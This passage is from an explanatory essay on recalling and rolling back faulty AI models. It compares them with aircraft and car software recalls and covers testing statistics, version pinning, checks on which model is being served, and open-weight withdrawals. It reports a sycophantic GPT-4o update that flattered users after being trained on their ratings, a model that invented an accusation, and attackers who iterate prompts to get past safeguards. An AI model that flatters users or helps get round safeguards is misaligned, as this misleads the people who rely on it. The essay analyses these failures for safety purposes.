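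If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Dangerous answers still possible per day, out of 5,000 dose questions |
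|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |

The invented provider's model gave 100 dangerous answers a day before the patch. After 300 clean trials, the provider can be confident that the patch helped, because the old model would have had only about a 0.2% chance of passing them all. But the new model might still give up to 50 dangerous answers a day. To be confident that the rate of dangerous answers is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one of those trials fails, it needs about 47,000 in total, with no other failures.

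A model can answer 30,000 questions in an afternoon, but a person or another model has to grade the answers. If the test finds no dangerous answers in n questions, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/n. That bound rises to about 3.3/n if the grader misses one dangerous answer in ten. The questions also have to resemble what people really ask, because a model that answers textbook questions safely may still give a dangerous answer to a worried parent typing at night.

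Outsiders can't calculate a bound this way from Waymo's months without citations, because they don't know n, the number of stopped school buses its cars encountered.

### Why adaptive users break the calculation

The rule of three requires independent trials, and test questions often aren't independent. If testers reword each of 300 questions 100 times, they have 30,000 prompts, but a model that answers one version safely will probably answer the others safely too. In the worst case, the test gives little more information than 300 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

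People who want a dangerous answer cause a deeper problem, because they learn from each attempt. Suppose a patch fails on only 1 in 10,000 attack prompts chosen at random. A program that tries 50,000 such prompts has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. An attacker who uses each refusal to improve the next prompt may need far fewer. The attacker can then reuse the successful prompt and post it online, where thousands of people may copy it. The failure rate in real use can then rise sharply, even though the model has not changed since the test.

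The bound is still useful for accidental harm, such as wrong doses given to people who want the right one. For deliberate misuse, a provider should instead report how hard skilled testers tried to get around the patch, including how many took part, how long they had, what they knew about the patch and whether they could adapt their attacks to it. A result such as "Ten experts who knew how the filter worked found no reliable bypass in 500 hours" is harder to turn into a percentage than 30,000 clean trials, but it describes the risk of deliberate misuse better. It also goes out of date, because attackers keep working after testing ends.

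## How is a return to an earlier version carried out and checked?

When a new release turns out to be dangerous, the quickest remedy is often to return to the previous one. The manufacturer already has that version, and customers have used it long enough to find most of its faults. A new patch is untried, and engineers have to write and test it while people are still using the faulty product.

A rollback is also easier to check than a patch. Engineers who test a patch have to show that some new behaviour is safe. After a rollback, they can start by checking whether the product is the same as it was before the update.

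### When the old version will not do

A rollback doesn't help if the old version has the same defect, which can happen when the defect goes unnoticed for several releases. The old version may also have a different defect that the new one fixed. For example, an AI provider that goes back to last month's safeguards could reopen every bypass it has closed since.

Stored data can also make it hard to return to an earlier version. If an update converts customers' records to a new format on Monday and the provider goes back to the old program on Wednesday, that program may be unable to open the records. The provider then has to convert them back or restore a copy made before the update, which loses whatever customers have entered since.

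Some security rules forbid downgrades altogether. Many devices block older software, even versions the manufacturer once approved, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known security flaw. Apple, for example, stops authorising old iPhone software some time after it releases a new version. A manufacturer can still restore the old code by releasing it under a higher version number, but it then has to sign and test another release, which takes time.

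The old software may also be unsafe on newer hardware. Airbus describes what happens when an airline fits an older flight computer to an A320 with sharklets, the upturned wingtips on newer aircraft. The older computer lacks a function that limits wing loads, so the wings can experience loads that the designers never studied.

### The A320 software reversal

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in clear weather when the nose of the Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records.

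JetBlue traced the problem to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control its pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the airline replaced that computer, tested the system, found no further faults and cleared it for service. This was a reasonable repair for a broken part, but if the replacement ran the same software, it had the same weakness.

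Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The weakness affected one type of computer, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator, the surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, could move by itself and overload the aircraft's structure. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, attributes the weakness to a software update. Earlier versions did not have the weakness, so airlines could return to one of them.

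Airbus and the regulators acted before anyone had proved that this weakness caused the JetBlue incident. In its preliminary assessment, Airbus had identified the software design only as a possible contributing factor, and the NTSB was still investigating. Waiting for certainty would have been hard to justify, because the worst case was so bad and most aircraft could get the older software quickly.

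On 28 November Airbus alerted the airlines, and regulators in Europe and the US issued emergency directives. EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) named L104 as the affected version and L103+ as the acceptable one. Airlines had to make the change before an aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work.

Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) sets out the procedure. On an aircraft that can load software directly, an engineer had to:

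1. read the part numbers of both computers to see whether they had L104;
2. open a circuit breaker, secure it and tag it;
3. load L103+ onto the first computer;
4. read the part number again to make sure that the computer now had L103+;
5. close the breaker and do the same for the second computer.

Under general aviation rules, an authorised person must then sign the aircraft's release to service before it may fly. The airline also had to report the work to Airbus within a week. Each rollback therefore had a reading before the change, a reading after it and a person responsible for the result. Ford's dealers had recorded many software repairs as complete without taking a reading after the change.

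The second reading proves only that the computer has L103+. Engineers did not test each aircraft under solar radiation. Airbus concluded from its analysis of the fault that L103+ was safe, and the checks on each aircraft relied on that analysis being right.

Some aircraft or computers could not load software this way, so engineers had to remove both ELACs and install others that already had L103+. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a short grounding to return to the earlier software. The first estimate was that 1,000 aircraft would need the slower hardware change, but a day later Reuters' *Airbus eases estimate of A320 recall impact, sources say* (2025) reported a smaller number.

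### Why the airlines finished so quickly

By 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work, a completion rate of more than 98%, according to Airbus (2025). Tesla's Autopilot recall was 94.4% complete more than six months after the first updates went out, even though Tesla could send its software over the air, while the airlines' engineers had to carry a device into each cockpit.

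The main reason is probably that an unrepaired aircraft could not carry passengers. Airlines also have maintenance staff on duty, and Airbus had to reach hundreds of operators rather than 2 million car owners. But the comparison suggests that how a fix is delivered matters less than whether people may keep using the product without it.

The weak point in the A320 recall was the records of which aircraft ran which software version. Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that Airbus did not have a complete, current list because airlines report changes with a delay. The alert contained no serial numbers, so airlines spent about a day working out which of their aircraft it covered. One large airline also had too few of the devices that load the software. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives;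 Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, but the agency estimated that only about 550 might need the change, at three hours of work each.

In the rollback, airlines gave up the safety improvements in L104 to remove a more urgent danger. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) had recommended L104 as a way to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. L104 limited how far pilots could raise the nose after some of the normal protections had failed, which delays a stall. It also kept several protections working after certain double failures.

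In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive. It keeps the ban on reinstalling L104 on repaired aircraft, which matters because a spare computer may still have it. It accepts later computers that Airbus has approved, so airlines no longer have to stay on L103+. It also gives airlines seven days to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft, since pilots need instructions that match their aircraft's software.

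### What UN Regulation 156 requires of cars

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires carmakers to prepare for failed updates before they sell a car. The European Union and Japan apply it, but the US does not.

The regulation requires a manufacturer to identify every initial and updated version of the software that matters for a car's approval, and to keep data for checking that the software is intact. Many cars carry an identification number for this software, called the RXSWIN, which an inspector can read through a standard port. The manufacturer must also record each update's purpose, which cars it was meant for and whether it was compatible with their last known configuration. With records like these, Airbus could have put serial numbers in its alert.

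If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish the update and carry out a possible recovery. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering and tell the driver whether the installation succeeded.

These rules deal well with an update that does not install properly. They help less when bad software installs successfully, because nothing triggers the car to restore the earlier version. Two failures in the US show the difference.

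In November 2023 the electric carmaker Rivian sent some vehicles the wrong build of an update, with the wrong security certificates, which devices use to check that software is genuine. The central screens of affected vehicles stopped working, and some drivers lost their speed display, although the vehicles could generally still drive. Rivian's head of software blamed a "fat finger" error. The company cancelled the update and warned that some vehicles might need a physical repair, but then developed a fix it could send remotely. Comparing the outgoing file with the version testers had approved would probably have caught the mistake.

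A more dangerous failure occurred in October 2025, when Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, sent an update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Some of them lost drive power after installing it, in some cases at speed on the road, well after the installation had finished. Stellantis withdrew the update and sent out a corrected one. Its support staff advised owners to avoid the hybrid and electric modes until they had the correction. A safety check at the end of the installation would have found nothing wrong, so a manufacturer also needs to send updates to a few cars first and monitor how they drive.

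Both companies recovered by sending newer software. That can be the only practical way if the car has not kept the old version, but owners then have to wait while engineers write the fix.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI had the old version ready when it decided to remove its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and briefly explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. On 2 May, it published a more detailed account of the training and the release decision.

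The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings probably made the flattery worse.

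Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. But none of them specifically flagged sycophancy, and the company had no release test that measured it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, though their trial was bound to be misleading about sycophancy because people tend to enjoy flattery. OpenAI relied on these results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

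After completing the release on Friday 25 April, OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday. Willison quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the original system message had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". That claim was too optimistic, or at least incomplete, because the update had also changed the model's weights, as the AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out. OpenAI started to replace the weights on Monday.

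The rollback reached free users first. On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it was complete for them and that he hoped paying users would follow that day, as Peters reported for The Verge. By late Tuesday all users had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

The rollback may have returned users to a milder form of the same problem. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates, which suggests that the trouble began before the update OpenAI removed. The company described the restored version as more balanced, but neither account gives test results for the two versions.

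OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy, unreliability and deception as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who had agreed to test them.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
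- Users would get more control, including a choice of default personalities.

Most of these promises are about preventing bad releases. None commits OpenAI to specific steps for the next rollback, such as meeting a deadline, notifying affected users or publishing a check of the restored version.

### Was it a recall?

OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problem, the first part of a recall, within about two days of completing the release. But it had already overlooked its own testers' doubts, and its account lists user feedback among the signals that revealed the fault.

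Anyone who read the news or OpenAI's blog could learn about the rollback, but neither account mentions a message to the people who had used the faulty version. OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Someone who had asked on Saturday for advice about stopping a medicine had no particular reason to look for a blog post on Tuesday, whereas the owner of a recalled car would get a letter. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the original update and that its release notes had contained too little information.

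The rollback was fast and probably effective for new conversations, but it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. Neither account describes any correction to the memories ChatGPT had stored for users during those days.

In accounting for the result, OpenAI explained its mistake more frankly than most manufacturers do in a recall filing, but it published no figures for how many people had received the update, how many conversations had gone badly or how much sycophancy fell afterwards. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's statements with its actions, responded to a newspaper article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Without a record of which version each person was using, outsiders can't tell which of these cases involved the April update.

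OpenAI voluntarily did much of what a recall requires. The biggest gaps were in notifying users individually and showing that the remedy had worked. No regulator received a formal report that it could use to check the company's account.

### Proving that the old model is back

OpenAI said on 2 May that GPT-4o traffic was using the previous version, but the public could not check this. A provider could offer better proof than its own statement.

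Checking a rollback could start with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. If someone alters even one of a model's billions of weights, the hash almost certainly changes completely. A provider could calculate a hash for each release, sign it digitally, and publish it or give it to an auditor, which would not reveal the weights. After a rollback, each server would calculate the hash of the weights it had loaded, and the provider would compare the result with the signed record. This resembles reading the part number on an A320, but it is stronger evidence because the hash depends on the contents of the file and is not just a label.

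The signed record should list the weights, system instructions, classifiers and their thresholds, and routing rules that belong together, because an untested combination can behave unexpectedly. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on Sunday and went back to the old weights over the next two days. For a while, ChatGPT therefore ran the new weights with a revised prompt, and it could then have run the old weights with either prompt.

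If the provider has closed a dangerous bypass since the earlier release, it should restore the old weights but keep the current safeguards. This combination is new, so the provider should test it and disclose that it is new instead of describing it as a simple return to the previous version.

A hash also can't show that the file on a server is the one being used to answer customers. The server could store the right model and pass requests to another. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the software running inside it. If customers receive such a statement with their answers, they don't have to rely entirely on the provider's logs, though they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the system.

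A return to an earlier version has to be confirmed separately in each region and on each cloud host. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a routing error had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. The company began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform and Google's cloud on 16 September, and on Amazon's on 18 September. If it had checked only its own servers before announcing success, Amazon's customers could have had the fault for two more days.

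Sampling can miss a small group of servers still running the faulty version. Suppose the invented provider rolls back its hosted models, which handle 9.5 million requests a day, but misses a group of servers that answers 1% of them. The faulty version would still answer 95,000 requests a day. A tester who sends 100 requests at random has a 37% chance of missing those servers, and needs to send about 300 for a 95% chance of reaching them. A complete list of servers, each with the hash of the model it runs, would reveal the problem immediately.

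Finally, the provider should check the model's behaviour by repeating the cases that exposed the fault and confirming that the dangerous answers have become as rare as they were before the update. It should also rerun the tests that the old version originally passed. If the hashes match but the model still behaves differently from the old version, the fault probably lies in the prompt, the safeguards, the stored data or the software that runs the model.

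### Can outsiders check which model is answering?

Researchers have developed ways to test a hosted model without access to the provider's servers. They put the same questions to the hosted model and to a trusted copy, then compare the answers. The wording will differ even if the models are identical, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The tester therefore has to compare the two sets of answers as a whole instead of looking for exact matches.

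Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing*, which they presented in 2025, does this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If x and x′ are two answers from the hosted model, y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and k is a score for how similar two answers are, the squared discrepancy is:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The result is close to zero if both collections come from the same model and higher if the models differ, because answers from one model resemble one another more than they resemble another model's answers. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two collections many times to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

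With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the best version of this test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. When the researchers tried it on 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. The test does not show why the answers differ, and the reason need not be dishonest. A host may, for instance, compress a model to save memory or use different settings.

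*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai and colleagues, also found that text-only tests had trouble detecting a compressed copy of the same model, or a provider that substituted another model for only some requests. Tests that use the probability of each word do better, but many providers don't disclose these probabilities. The paper describes trusted hardware as a more dependable solution. Chauvin and colleagues tracked word probabilities and reported that their method could detect a change as small as a single step of further training.

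Substitution seems to be most common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, often for people who can't buy access directly. It identified 17 such services that academic papers had used and audited three of them. In about 46% of the identity tests, the model did not match the advertised name. A developer's rollback may never reach customers of such a service, who may not be using the developer's model at all.

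For a closed model such as GPT-4o, outsiders have no trusted copy of the weights. A customer can instead ask the model a fixed set of questions regularly and save the answers. After a rollback, the customer compares the new answers with those from before the faulty update. If they differ clearly, something has not returned to its earlier state. If they match, the rollback has probably reached the servers that answered this customer, at least for the kinds of question in the set.

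The saved answers need to come from a period when the model was working normally. According to The Decoder's report *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI's developer alias chatgpt-4o-latest continued to point to the newest ChatGPT model, and the company offered GPT-4.1 to developers who wanted something steadier. A developer who began saving answers from that alias on 26 April could have recorded the sycophantic version's answers as normal and then mistaken the repair for a fault.

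## What happens to a recall when customers pin versions or hold their own copies?

When a provider points an alias to a repaired model, customers who call the alias get the repair automatically. Customers who pinned the old snapshot keep the fault, because they asked the provider not to change their model. People who downloaded the weights may never learn of the fault.

### Why customers pin

Providers recommend pinning. In 2025 Anthropic advised developers to use dated versions in production and to keep the "latest" aliases for experiments. OpenAI gave similar advice in documentation that *Backward compatibility* reproduces, and warned that the same prompt could work differently from one snapshot to the next.

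An update can break a customer's product even when the new model is just as good as the old one. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided some of the early evidence. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the model had not necessarily become worse at programming, because the June version tended to put formatting marks around its code and the test ran each answer exactly as written. They were right about the model's ability, but a company whose software ran those answers automatically would still have had a broken product.

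More recent complaints come from developers who lost a version they relied on. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one developer wrote that they had found only one older Gemini model that did a particular task in their app reliably. They said Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90% of the time on the same task, though this is only one person's account. In a forum post about the retirement of a Gemini preview model, another customer said their system relied mainly on a Gemini model's output to make decisions, so even minor changes in that output were a serious risk.

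Customers also pin versions so that they can repeat a result. A hospital that tested a snapshot on 2,000 old cases knows how that snapshot performs, and an auditor who wants to check the hospital's figures needs the same model. If the provider later finds a dangerous fault in the snapshot, the hospital's tests evidently missed it and are weaker evidence than they seemed. But the hospital still has no evidence about how the replacement performs.

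### What the providers promise

Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Azure cloud, keeps the weights of generally available models fixed, as Anthropic does. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft don't keep snapshots available forever. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises longer notice for most models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Microsoft sets a retirement date when it launches a model, usually 18 months ahead, and refuses all requests for an extension.

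| Provider | Usual notice | What happens to pinned requests at the end | Exception for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants | They fail | Notice can be shorter |
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail | None stated |
| Google's Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews; about 4 weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google often sends them to a newer model | None stated |
| Microsoft's Azure | 60 days | They fail or move to a newer model, depending on the type of deployment and the customer's settings | Emergency retirement with shorter notice |

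These notice periods are meant for retirements. A provider that kept to them in a recall could leave a dangerous model running for months, so the exceptions matter more than the notice periods themselves. Anthropic states no exceptions, but a government can still order a model offline despite a promise of notice, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

Ordinary notice periods are not always reliable either. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half of what OpenAI promises for generally available models, and it gives no reason in its list of shutdowns.

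Google has gone furthest in moving customers between models without their consent. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, Google said that it had not deprecated the Gemini 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice. But Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated 2.5 Pro on 2 November and rerouted its traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Gemini 3.8 Flash had dropped some settings that developers might have been using, so the change could break programs as well as alter answers.

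Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, has handled retirement differently. It blocks new access a month before the retirement date, and afterwards requests typically return an error. An error is easier to notice than a silent switch to another model. If a hospital's dose checker stops working, the staff know they have to look up the dose themselves, but if it switches models without their knowledge, they may trust answers that nobody has tested. For an emergency-call system with no backup, though, a sudden stop could do more harm than an untested replacement.

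Microsoft lets many customers choose in advance whether their deployment is upgraded whenever there is a new default version, only when the old version retires, or never, in which case it stops working on the retirement date. Customers who pay for reserved capacity have to migrate by hand. The automatic upgrade can be a large change. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1 in eight regions where GPT-5.1 had not previously been available as a standard deployment.

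A recall might have to deal with separate timetables for the same snapshot. OpenAI will keep serving one of those snapshots, from August 2024, to its own customers until January 2027. On Azure, versions of it that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples, can run until October 2027.

### Do changes to the safeguards reach pinned models?

Safeguards can change around a pinned model if the same company runs them for all its hosted versions. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights fixed but not its classifiers, and it tells customers that if a stable model starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is a change in the surrounding system. The other three providers are less explicit about what happens to the safeguards. Developers shouldn't assume that pinning a model freezes its safeguards.

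In a recall, the provider can protect pinned customers within hours by strengthening the filters around their model, without changing the model itself. That protection doesn't extend to every host. Amazon and Google run Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates, so Anthropic would need to arrange a fix with them too. Azure lets approved customers weaken or switch off some of its content filters, so strengthening a filter doesn't help a customer who has switched it off.

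A filter also has to recognise the fault. Instructions for making a nerve agent name chemicals and steps that a classifier can learn to spot. A wrong drug dose looks much like a right one, so the classifier might need to know the patient's weight and the correct dose. Sycophancy is even harder to detect, because a flattering sentence may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

Customers who pinned a version to get reproducible results may be annoyed when the safeguards change. A new filter can block requests that the model answered correctly in their tests. The provider should at least tell them when it made the change, so that they can distinguish a safety fix from a fault in their own software.

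### Yanked software packages

Programmers have dealt with a milder form of this problem for years. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is a public collection of code that Python programs can install. If a developer deletes a broken release from it, programs that depend on exactly that release can no longer be installed. This often affects careful developers who pinned their versions.

Donald Stufft's PEP 592, a 2019 proposal that PyPI adopted, offers a compromise called yanking. The developer marks a release as yanked and can give a reason. Installers must then skip that release if another one meets the request. They may still install it for someone who asked for that exact version, and pip, the standard installer, does so with a warning. The developer can also undo the yank.

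Suppose version 2.1 of a package is recalled because of a serious bug. Someone who asks for "version 2.0 or later" now gets 2.0 or 2.2, but someone who asks for exactly 2.1 still gets it. This keeps old programs working and lets researchers repeat earlier work, but it leaves people who pinned the bad version exposed, along with anyone who uses their programs. A warning appears during installation, but in many companies an automated system installs the package and nobody reads its output.

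A provider could yank a snapshot in the same way by closing it to new customers, never pointing an alias to it, and attaching a warning to every answer it gives existing customers. Azure already closes models to new customers after 12 months, and in September 2026 Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, although its reason was capacity.

Yanking is enough when a fault is only inconvenient or customers can work around it. It is too weak for a model that gives patients dangerous doses, because the patients never agreed to the pin and won't see the warning. PyPI's administrators remove malicious packages altogether rather than rely on yanking.

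### How much use stays exposed?

Once a provider has repaired its alias, the exposure that remains is easy to write down:

residual exposure = pinned share × share of pinned use not yet moved + share of use on copies out of reach

For the invented provider, pinned snapshots handle 25% of requests and customers' own copies handle 5%. Just after the alias repair, residual exposure is 25% × 100% + 5%, or 30%, which is 3 million requests a day. When customers have moved 60% of the pinned use, it is 25% × 40% + 5%, or 15%. When they have moved all of it, the 5% from customers' own copies remains, and work with the pinned customers can't reduce it. The copies count because someone is probably still using them, as with a car whose owner never got the recall letter.

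The provider can choose how strongly to press customers to replace the recalled version. The table is based on three assumptions: the provider repairs the alias at once, customers voluntarily move 1% of the original pinned use off the old version each day, and nobody repairs the copies.

| What the provider does about pinned use | Unprotected share after 60 days | Unprotected requests over 60 days |
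|---|---|---|
| Asks customers to move | 15% | 135 million |
| Asks, then forces everyone over on day 60 | 5% | 135 million |
| Forces everyone over after 7 days | 5% | 47 million |
| Filters all hosted versions after 2 days | 5% | 35 million |

A forced cutover with 60 days' notice achieves a much higher completion rate than voluntary migration, but it prevents no harm until the notice period ends.

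The last row makes the filter look better than it is, because 10% of all use still runs on the faulty weights behind it. If the filter misses one dangerous answer in ten, the 100 million pinned requests it screens carry about as much risk as 10 million unprotected ones. The total is then equivalent to 45 million unprotected requests, which is close to the result of forcing everyone over after a week but doesn't require moving any customer to an untested model.

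A provider that looks only at an average can miss the customers who matter most. In the invented example, hospitals on a pinned snapshot send most of the questions about drug doses, and they are likely to move late because they have the most testing to do. The provider could move most of its pinned traffic off the old model while that model still receives most of the dangerous questions.

### When is a forced cutover justified?

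Customers have a fair case against being forced off a pinned version. They may have spent months testing a model for one job, and the provider doesn't know what that job is. A replacement that scores better on general tests could be worse at reading one hospital's discharge letters. Short deadlines make switching harder, and some customers start late. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its API in July, and in June VentureBeat reported that developers who still relied on the model had less than a month left to switch.

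The better argument for forcing the change is that the risk often falls on people other than the customer who pinned the model. A company may accept a known risk to its users to avoid the cost of retesting its software. Car owners who ignore a recall also endanger other people, but the provider of a hosted model can withdraw a dangerous version already in use, which carmakers mostly can't do.

The decision should depend on how severe the fault is and whether a milder measure would work. If a filter reliably catches the dangerous answers, the provider can protect people immediately and give customers a few months to test the new model. If no filter works and the fault could kill someone, even a few days' notice may be too long. For a fault between these extremes, the provider could open the repaired model for testing at once and set a short deadline. Azure's normal retirement schedule, which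 offers a replacement about 90 days before the old model retires, would be slow for a recall.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers agree on emergency measures in their customer contracts and arrange fallback options in advance. In one of their scenarios, criminals misuse a model through automated agents, and the company limits everyone's use except that of pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. That exemption makes sense when the danger comes from other users, but if the fault is wrong medical advice, exempting a hospital could leave its patients at risk. Contracts should therefore exempt customers from particular kinds of restriction, not from recalls in general.

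### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day, though developers could still call GPT-4o through the API. Some ChatGPT users complained that their workflows had broken, and others said they had lost something like a friend. About a day later, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. He later called it a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people relied on them for their work.

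GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI retired it there on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

This was a product decision, not a recall, so OpenAI could reverse it without putting a known defect back into use. A provider that removed a popular model for safety reasons would probably face the same anger, but it would have to keep the model withdrawn. Explaining the fault clearly would help, because users may otherwise mistake the recall for an upgrade they didn't ask for.

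The episode also shows that popularity is poor evidence of safety. Many people missed GPT-4o's warmth, and a few months earlier OpenAI had removed a version of the same model for flattering its users. Someone who depends on a chatbot's approval might be the most upset if it is removed and also the most at risk if it stays. The provider should take that distress seriously when it plans the change, for example by giving notice and offering a replacement with a similar tone, but the distress isn't a reason to keep a dangerous version.

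Anthropic acknowledges that many users value particular models for their own sake, and it hopes to make old ones available again in some form. It has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. After a recall, investigators could use the preserved weights to reproduce the fault. A provider that reopened its archive to the public would need to exclude recalled models or put safeguards around them.

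### Copies the developer does not run

Some customer-held copies are much easier to repair than others. A manufacturer can send a new version of the model built into a phone, as it can with the software in a connected car, though the owner may postpone the update. Apple lets app developers customise the language model on its devices with small add-on files called adapters. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers have to retrain their adapters when Apple replaces the model.

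Some organisations run a provider's model on their own premises. Google sells Gemini in a form that can run on a network with no internet connection, for customers such as governments with secret data. A fix can't reach such a network over the internet, so someone has to bring it in, install it and report back. But the provider knows who the customer is and can require updates in the contract.

When a provider repairs a model, any model already fine-tuned from it still has weights derived from the faulty version. The extra training may have preserved the fault, removed it or made it worse, so somebody has to test the fine-tuned model. The usual repair is to fine-tune the corrected model on the same data and repeat the tests.

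That repair is about to become harder for some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model. If a fault turned up in one of them after that date, the customer could not retrain it on a corrected version and would have to add a filter, switch to a different model or make a special arrangement with OpenAI.

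With open weights, the developer usually doesn't know who has copies. People compress the files to run on cheaper machines, merge them with other models, and upload the results under new names. A host that searches for the hash of the recalled file won't find these versions.

### WizardLM-2 and Gemma

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, and removed it within about a day. The team said it had forgotten a required toxicity test, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. It promised to finish the test and publish the models again.

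By the time Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, other people had downloaded the weights. They uploaded copies to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and commercial hosts offered the largest version to paying customers. Microsoft does not appear to have published the model again, but anyone could still get it from these other sources.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because a test was missing, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The surviving copies may therefore have done no more harm than copies of similar models. The missing test was still a problem for the recall, because people who kept a copy had no official result from which to judge whether they should stop using it. Microsoft could have published the test results even if it never restored the download.

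Google's withdrawal of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, was much narrower. On 30 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had generated a false rape allegation against her, with links to news articles that did not support it. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. The company said it had built Gemma for developers and had never meant it to answer the public's factual questions.

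Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and the weights stayed available for download. Google had closed the easiest way for an ordinary person to ask Gemma a question, which probably reduced the number of people who mistook it for a reliable source, but Google had not changed the model. A developer could still have used Gemma in a public chatbot, where it could have repeated the same falsehood.

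Gemma came back to AI Studio on 2 April 2026, when Google released two Gemma 4 models there and through the API. These were new models, not a repaired version of the old one. Google did not mention the earlier complaint in its release note, so users can't tell from the note whether the new models are less likely to invent accusations.

### What notices, takedowns and licences can do

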